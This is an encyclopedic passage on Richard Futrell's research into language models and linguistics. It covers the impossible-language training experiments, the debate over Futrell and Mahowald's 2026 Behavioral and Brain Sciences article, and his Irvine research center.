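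In the other paper, Futrell, Hahn and Jurafsky proposed sensitivity as a measure of how complex a task is. Sensitivity is the number of separate parts of an input that could each change the answer on their own. If the task is to decide whether a string of ten 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, the sensitivity is 10, because changing any digit reverses the answer. Deciding whether a film review is favorable usually has low sensitivity, because several words indicate the same verdict and changing one seldom reverses it.

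Networks learned low-sensitivity functions more easily. If the patterns of language mostly have low sensitivity, a network with no built-in knowledge of grammar could learn them more easily than arbitrary patterns. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) list low sensitivity and information locality as inductive biases of networks that seem to match real properties of language.

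### Impossible languages

Noam Chomsky holds that there is no such match. In his view, innate grammar limits which languages people can learn, so anyone who understood it could design languages that people couldn't learn. In a 2023 essay in *The New York Times*, he, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If so, we could learn nothing about people from their success with English. The essay linked to only one experiment, a 2020 study in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers showed that recurrent networks could learn subject–verb agreement in unnatural versions of English, including some with partly reversed sentences.

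Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim more broadly. Futrell and Mahowald were among the authors, with Julie Kallini and Christopher Potts of Stanford. They altered an English corpus by rule and trained a new model on each version. GPT-2, the transformer they used, breaks rare words into pieces called tokens, so that "bookshelf" becomes "books", "he" and "lf". Most of the rules therefore rearrange tokens. For "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." they give:

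| Version | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | New random order for every sentence | no fixed result |
| Fixed shuffle | One arbitrary order for each sentence length | cleans He messy books he lf very . his |
| Local shuffle | Same reordering within every three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Even–odd | Every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
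| Partial reversal | Reverse everything after a marker (◆) | He cleans his very messy books ◆ . lf he |
| Full reversal | Reverse everything | . lf he ◆ books messy very his cleans He |
| Token hop | Verb ending (◆) four tokens after the verb | He clean his very messy books ◆ he lf . |
| Word hop | Verb ending (◆) four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf ◆ . |

Each group had a control with ordinary word order and the same markers. For the hops, the control was "He clean ◆ his very messy bookshelf."

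The corpus, BabyLM, has about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child might encounter. For each version, the team trained five copies of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch for 3,000 steps (10 to 12 passes through the data). They tested the models on 10,000 sentences during training and measured perplexity, which is average surprisal converted back from a logarithm. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

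Clear differences appeared after about 500 training steps. In all three groups, the control had the lowest perplexity. The random shuffle had the highest, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local ones, where smaller windows gave lower perplexity than larger ones. The reversals were much closer to their control, and the hops differed only slightly from theirs.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with about 10 million words in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. Their GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.2 on ordinary English, 30.3 on the even–odd version, 36.8 on a fixed shuffle and 42.7 on a random shuffle. Full reversal raised perplexity only from 21.0 to 21.2.

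Because the hop results were so close, Kallini and colleagues measured surprisal at the verb endings. It was lowest when the ending directly followed the verb. Counting tokens was easier for the model than counting words, which makes sense because tokens are its basic units. The team then took a sentence with a singular subject and replaced the model's internal states with those from the plural version of the sentence. All three models used the same mechanism to carry the subject's number to the place where the ending was due, but the control model learned it earlier in training.

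They attributed the preference for real English to information locality. Reversing a sentence leaves the distances between its words unchanged, which may explain why reversal did so little damage. The paper won a Best Paper Award at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional society.

### Objections and replies

In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024), Tim Hunter, a linguist at UCLA, objected to the hop comparison. Linguists' claim about counting concerns words that belong together but stand apart. To turn "The dog in the corner will bark" into a question, English speakers move "will" to the front. The rule depends on constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence, and no counting rule such as "move the third word" works for every sentence. Hunter pointed out that the control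 put the ending right next to the verb. The experiment therefore compared counting with adjacency, and its result could simply reflect an extra rule to learn.

He suggested comparing a verb ending placed four words after the verb, as in "He clean the bookshelf with glee ◆", with one placed after the verb's object, as in "He clean the bookshelf ◆ with glee". Building such a corpus requires parsing every sentence, and linguists would dispute some of the parses. Hunter's objection is sound, but it doesn't affect the shuffle results. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (Kallini and Potts, 2025), a commentary on a later article by Futrell and Mahowald, mentions Hunter's argument only briefly. It doesn't contest the argument, and it treats his pairs as new test cases.

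In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), Bowers and Mitchell, who had run the 2020 experiment, argued that only two of the impossible languages had been hard for GPT-2 to learn. One was random, and the other amounted to a different random language for each sentence length. Any learner would struggle with those, they argued, so the more important result was that GPT-2 learned several others almost as easily as English.

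Futrell and Mahowald replied that every altered version had been harder to learn than English. They also argued that a model can be informative even if it learns impossible languages. People may be able to learn such languages too, since volunteers in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible variant of Italian about as fast and as accurately as real Italian.

The reply is right about the published results, although Kallini and colleagues themselves called the differences among the hops minimal. The complexity argument also doesn't fit the even–odd shuffle, which applies one short, reversible rule to every sentence but still raised perplexity by 30 percent in Jia and colleagues' runs. But Bowers and Mitchell are right that a model can learn a language that linguists consider impossible nearly as well as it learns English. The evidence supports a preference for nearby dependencies, which is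 much weaker than the limits Chomsky attributes to people.

Others questioned the ranking of the languages. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) called it arbitrary, since no theory establishes what makes one impossible language more impossible than another. Kallini and colleagues had acknowledged that linguists have no agreed definition of an impossible language. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) cited a study, co-written by Futrell's collaborator Ramscar, in which models did not distinguish English from English written backward.

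### Other languages and larger models

Studies of other languages have had mixed results. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, including Wilcox, trained GPT-2 on translations of the same sentences in 12 languages. Throughout training, each real language had lower perplexity than all its shuffled and reversed versions, except that Italian with neighboring tokens swapped had slightly, but not significantly, lower perplexity than real Italian. But real languages weren't always easier than shuffled versions of other languages, since Russian, Turkish and Arabic were all harder than English shuffled in groups of three.

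Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, reached the opposite conclusion using Wikipedia text in nine languages. GPT-2 usually learned the real and altered languages equally easily, and sometimes it did better on the altered one. Some of their changes were milder, such as swapping only the first and third words of each sentence. They also divided text at spaces, whereas Yang and colleagues mostly used word pieces. Either difference could affect the results, so the preference for real languages may depend on how it is tested.

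Larger models complicate matters further. Jia and colleagues also trained modern models on the altered corpora and reported how far perplexity rose above the matching control:

| Version | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | +84% | +34% | +39% |
| Fixed shuffle | +58% | +22% | +17% |
| Even–odd | +30% | +13% | +10% |
| Partial reversal | +10% | +6% | +3% |
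| Word hop | +33% | +2% | +1% |

They concluded that scale lets models master impossible languages by relying on meaning instead of grammar. But most of the drop in the table comes between GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen model, and a further 28-fold increase in size changes much less. The Qwen models had already trained on 18 trillion tokens before they saw the altered text, so they may instead have been learning to translate it back into languages they knew. Chomsky's claim is about learning an impossible language from nothing, which is a different task.

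Kallini and Potts favor changing the models over enlarging them. Transformers in effect remember long stretches of text perfectly, and they suggest that limiting this memory might strengthen the models' preference for local patterns and bring them closer to human language. In the theory of lossy-context surprisal, human listeners also have limited memory.

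## Language models, linguistics and AI: Futrell's public position, 2025 to 2026

Futrell set out his view of LMs most fully in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), which argues that LMs do not replace linguistic theory but should change it. His co-author, Kyle Mahowald, earned a doctorate in cognitive science at MIT in 2016 and now teaches linguistics at the University of Texas at Austin. The two have also written together on dependency length, demonstratives and impossible languages. They posted a preprint of the article in January 2025, and *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published it in July 2026 with 25 commentaries and a reply.

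### Two extremes

At one extreme, some scholars hold that linguists can learn nothing from LMs. They point out that LMs work differently from brains and need far more words than a child hears. Some compare neural networks to epicycles, the circles moving on circles that Ptolemy used to model the paths of the planets. Enough epicycles can fit any path, so their good fit did not explain why planets move as they do. In the same way, a network that can approximate any pattern would not explain English by approximating it.

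At the other extreme, some engineers and cognitive scientists dismiss linguistic theory because it contributed little to the only machines that use language well. Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. Futrell and Mahowald objected that without linguistic theory, researchers would lose hard-won discoveries and have no clear way to ask why human language is the way it is.

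Futrell and Mahowald's article opens with Norm, a linguist, and Claudette, an engineer, planning a reunion lunch after drifting apart for decades. Heinz and Rawski (2026), in *You can't be neutral on a moving train*, called the article's centrism an illusion and wrote that "Norm is on the menu". Futrell and Mahowald answered that linguistic theory contains the best description anyone has of what people know about their language.

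Heinz and Rawski have a point, though, because Futrell and Mahowald did take sides within linguistics in the article. They rejected the idea that the study of formal grammar must come before other work on language, and they called LMs a proof of concept for usage-based theories, in which grammar emerges from patterns of use.

### Learning, processing and structure

Many generalizations fit any set of data, so every learner needs an inductive bias. Generative linguists say this bias comes from Universal Grammar, an innate restriction on the grammars a child can consider. The restriction would explain how children learn from limited input and why languages vary only within limits. Statistical theory seemed to support this reasoning, since it predicted that a model flexible enough to memorize its data would generalize badly.

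Large neural networks did not behave as predicted. As researchers make a network more flexible, its errors on new data first fall, then rise as it starts to memorize, and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. The most flexible networks can represent absurd generalizations but tend to learn simple ones. Futrell and Mahowald concluded that soft preferences can serve the same purpose as hard restrictions. They wrote that the older explanation "is still a viable hypothesis, but it loses its elegance."

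They also cited a 2025 experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained networks on English-like text in which every subject stood next to its verb. Such text fits both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun before it. After "The key to the cabinets", the networks tended to produce "is" rather than "are", as people do.

These results undercut the claim that innate restrictions are logically necessary, but children may still have them. LMs also need orders of magnitude more text than children do. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledged the gap but doubted that built-in grammar would close it, because networks with built-in syntactic trees need only somewhat less data.

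Their account of processing draws on Futrell's earlier work on prediction and memory. Futrell and Mahowald also expected similarities in how people and LMs work internally, based on Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's contravariance principle. Hard problems have few solutions, unlike easy ones such as sorting numbers, so different systems that solve the same hard problem are likely to work alike. The main precedent is vision, where networks trained to recognize objects developed layers that resemble successive stages of the primate visual system.

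Futrell and Mahowald argued that linguists' categories are still useful even if a network's weights fully determine its behavior. They used an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett about imaginary aliens who can predict every human movement from atomic physics but have no concept of belief or desire. The aliens would know that a clump of atoms is about to move toward a coffee shop without knowing that someone wants coffee.

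Dennett calls beliefs "real patterns" because they make prediction much simpler, whether or not each belief matches something definite in the brain. By the same reasoning, "grammatical subject" is real if it explains verb agreement compactly, even if brains and networks compute agreement through messy, approximate processes.

Real patterns are compatible with many theories of grammar, but Futrell and Mahowald thought that LMs favor theories with gradual categories. The phrase "green tea", for example, means more than tea that is green but is not quite an idiom, so they considered it partly composed from its words and partly stored whole. In *What ever happened to meaning?*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) replied that the phrase has an exact literal meaning and a separate conventional one. Their analysis shows that the example does not require composition to come in degrees.

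### Are LMs only models of strings?

The harshest commentary came from Johan Bolhuis and three colleagues. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, they called LMs "useless for linguistics," arguing that LMs analyze strings of words, while the human mind recursively builds hierarchical structures that determine meaning. Their criticism of the impossible-languages work was part of this broader argument.

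Futrell and Mahowald see this as an example of a common error that they call the String Statistics Strawman. The straw man is the critics' picture of an LM. In their reconstruction, the argument has four steps:

1. Language is a formal system that generates sentences from structured representations.
2. LMs, like the simple Markov models of the 1950s, are statistical models trained on strings.
3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that the statistics of strings cannot capture such a system.
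4. Therefore LMs do not model language.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a system trained on strings can learn something more abstract than strings. Children learn language from sound but can represent more than sound. Probability doesn't rule out hierarchy either. Suppose a noun phrase is simple, like "the dog", 70 percent of the time (an invented figure) and otherwise contains another noun phrase, as in "the dog near the tree". This grammar is recursive and assigns a probability to every phrase it generates.

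The description is a fairly good fit for what Bolhuis and colleagues wrote. They said LMs were "not new", citing Andrey Markov's 1913 count of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. They also said the "probabilistic nature" of LMs was in "complete contrast" to the recursive mind, and concluded that an LM may quack like a duck but "in its current probabilistic form, it can never be one".

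But they also pointed out that children pass through stages in which they use structures that the adults around them don't, and that LMs show nothing similar. This objection doesn't depend on treating LMs as Markov models. Futrell and Mahowald agreed that the learning trajectories differ and called for more research on them.

In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) defended LMs more aggressively than Futrell and Mahowald did. Some critics had faulted ChatGPT for failing to draw a sentence's tree structure according to minimalist syntax, Chomsky's current framework. Lupyan replied that his five-year-old can't draw one either but uses language very well. He wrote that if a model can pass the Turing test without conforming to the theory, "so much the worse for minimalist syntax".

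Futrell and Mahowald agreed with Lupyan that large language models have learned to use language, and that explaining grammar is a different skill from having it. But they did not think the models had matched linguistic theory at explaining language, and they were less willing than Lupyan to count a mismatch against the theory.

### Similar behavior, different mechanisms

In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) accepted that LMs behave in strikingly human ways but denied that this makes them "model systems", as the article had called them. He organized his argument around David Marr's three levels of explanation: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure.

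Resnik mainly objected to using LMs to study human language without first showing that they share the relevant mechanisms with people. Similar behavior can come from different mechanisms. Sharks and dolphins both hunt prey, for example, but sharks can detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Medical researchers study tumors in mice and influenza in ferrets because they already know that those animals share the relevant mechanisms with people. In Resnik's view, there is no comparable evidence for LMs. He asked readers to imagine aliens who become excellent conversationalists by absorbing nearly everything ever written, and questioned why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours.

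The University of Maryland's *Maryland responds on linguistics and LLMs* (2026) names Resnik among six current and former members of the university who wrote commentaries. Two others, Sathvik Nair and Colin Phillips, also used Marr's levels. They welcomed LMs for estimating how predictable words are, but distinguished this from describing the mental steps people take to understand a sentence.

Futrell and Mahowald replied that they would gladly take up "cognitive xenobiology." They argued that if sharks with easily studied brains suddenly turned up, dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from them, even if the sharks hunted differently. The discovery would make the scientists question their assumptions about what catching prey requires.

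This is a good argument for studying LMs, but it doesn't establish that LMs and people share mechanisms. Whether they do depends partly on whether language is a single hard problem, as the contravariance principle requires. Resnik thinks it breaks into very distinct subproblems, which would leave more room for different solutions. Futrell and Mahowald cited evidence that people process sounds, grammar and meaning together. They also pointed to parallels between transformers and theories of human working memory, but acknowledged that convergence is not guaranteed.

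The practical disagreement is smaller than the theoretical one. Resnik recommends LMs as tools, and one of his examples is the 2022 model of memory and prediction that Futrell built with Hahn, Levy and Gibson.

### Generative or usage-based?

In *Not-So-Strange Love*, McCoy (2026) objected to the claim that LMs specifically support usage-based theories. He described meta-learning, in which researchers train a network on many small languages that a theory allows. The network then starts learning a new language with a bias toward certain patterns, much as a child with Universal Grammar would.

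McCoy and colleagues had tried this in 2020 with a generative theory of syllables. The resulting network learned new syllable patterns from 100 examples, compared with 20,000 for a standard network, and generalized to words longer than any it had been trained on. It could also learn languages that the theory rules out, but needed far more data, so the theory's absolute limits had become biases in the network. McCoy suggested that existing LMs might have acquired similar biases, perhaps from training on computer code.

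The syllable result is impressive but comes from a small artificial task. In their commentary, Bowers and Mitchell said that a 2025 attempt to give LMs a universal grammar by a related method had not made them much more efficient with data.

Futrell and Mahowald agreed that LMs might have learned generative structures, which they said would be a "striking victory for generativism", but they considered the evidence uneven. LMs grew out of the tradition that studies words through the contexts they appear in, and their success shows that this approach can produce much richer systems than most people expected. Whether LMs also use the mechanisms of generative grammar remains to be tested.

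Some usage-based linguists didn't want the credit. In *No usage-based linguistics without language use*, Bunzeck, Zarrieß and colleagues (2026) argued that their tradition is about people acting together in the world, whereas LMs learn only from text. They cited a study of Finnish and Polish verb endings in which children mastered the "I" form before the "you" form, while a computational model did the reverse because "you" forms were much more frequent in the input.

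Futrell and Mahowald found much of this persuasive. The success of LMs therefore supports only one part of usage-based theory, learning from the distribution of words.

### Current limits and permanent ones

The second error Futrell and Mahowald named is the As Good As It Gets Assumption, the assumption that the limits of today's LMs, or of today's research on them, are permanent. Their historical example is Steven Pinker and Alan Prince's 1988 critique of an early neural network that formed English past tenses. Much of the critique concerned the network's odd way of representing sounds, which later researchers abandoned.

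This label describes the 2026 commentaries less accurately than the first label does. *Linguistics should not stop worrying about languages other than English* (Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson, 2026) reported on a gender agreement pattern in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99 percent of the grammatical sentences and 0.3 percent of the ungrammatical ones, while the best model from 2024 reached only 57 percent accuracy. The three linguists said that the value of language models did not depend on one experiment.

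Other critics also limited their claims to the present. Bunzeck and colleagues wrote "as of now", and a commentary by specialists in language evolution has "do not yet" in its title.

The label suits Bolhuis and colleagues better. They said that trillion-parameter models and enormous amounts of training were "absolutely required" for natural output, and cited Google's order for small nuclear reactors. But models a hundredth of that size can write fluent English. Futrell and Mahowald added that many of the models linguists train run on a laptop or a modest graphics card, and estimated that the electricity to train one costs about 36 cents.

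They expect that training that requires models to communicate or complete tasks will overcome some current limits, and they think AI agents will give linguists richer behavior to study. But Bunzeck and colleagues noted that in most experiments so far, training small models to communicate had made them worse at generating text and lowered their scores on language tests.

### Closed models

In *For robust research, center values, not technology*, Mark Dingemanse and Christine Cuskley (2026) argued that dependence on commercial LMs threatens honesty, transparency and independence in research. They were worried more about companies than about architecture. Thousands of papers from 2021 to 2023 relied on OpenAI's text-davinci-002, and nobody could repeat the work after OpenAI withdrew the model in late 2023.

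They also argued that a language model's abilities are hard to interpret when its training data is secret. A child who masters Russian case endings is impressive, but less so if the child has studied nearly every published description of them. Court evidence showed that Meta had trained its Llama models on a library of pirated books that includes thousands of works in linguistics.

Futrell and Mahowald accepted these as real shortcomings and pointed to Pythia and OLMo, models from nonprofit organizations that publish their training data and methods. Dingemanse and Cuskley had anticipated this answer and objected that the most widely used "open" models release only their weights. Both claims are true. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing fully open models, but results about the most capable commercial systems remain hard to check or repeat.

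### AI harm, interpretability and safety

The article's title adapts the title of Stanley Kubrick's nuclear satire *Dr. Strangelove or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb*, and several critics remarked on the irony. Futrell and Mahowald answered that they considered the atomic comparison apt. They wrote that they "see the potential for AI harm" and expect that making the AI age "go well" will take a lot of research and effort, as avoiding catastrophe did in the atomic age. They did not name particular harms or propose policies.

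Futrell and Mahowald also argued that linguistics and cognitive science can contribute to AI interpretability and safety. They consider linguistics, which offers compact explanations of complicated behavior, a counterexample to the doubt among some AI researchers that anyone will ever explain large networks in terms people can grasp. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, for example, wrote in 2025 that it may be "intractable to explain a terabyte-sized model succinctly enough". Linguistics also gives interpretability researchers concepts to look for, such as subjects and filler–gap dependencies.

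However, Futrell and Mahowald don't expect clean answers. In the original article, they imagined finding a single artificial neuron whose value was positive only when two words stood in a particular grammatical relation, but added that no real experiment would produce such a tidy result. Networks spread information across many units, and a sufficiently powerful method of analysis can find structure that isn't there. Futrell and Mahowald were more skeptical on this point than Raphaël Millière, a philosopher who supported much of their position, and suggested that linguists may have to accept "shades of gray".

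All these statements are joint, and the remarks on safety are brief. The article discloses that Mahowald had done unrelated contract work for OpenAI and lists no competing interests for Futrell. Futrell and Mahowald used Claude and ChatGPT to brainstorm, summarize and find literature for their reply.

Futrell does not appear to have taken a public position on AI regulation, timelines for more capable systems or the probability of a catastrophe. In a June 2024 talk, *The Place of Language Models in the Information-Theoretic Science of Language*, Futrell attributed the success of language models partly to constraints on information processing that they share with people. UC Irvine also lists comments by Futrell in *Scientific American*, Yahoo News and History, but does not give their subjects.

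### The Center for Language, Intelligence, and Computation

Futrell directs UC Irvine's Center for Language, Intelligence, and Computation, part of the School of Social Sciences. The center brings together researchers in language science, cognitive science, computer science, philosophy and other fields. Its founding date is unclear, but UC Irvine already described Futrell as director in November 2025.

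Many of the center's questions come from Futrell's own research, including why human language is the way it is and what function it serves. Others concern how language evolved, how it relates to thought, and how it will change as machines that can use it become common. On the center's home page, UC Irvine says that language models now produce and understand language at "nearly human levels" and show surprising reasoning abilities. The page does not describe specific projects or events.
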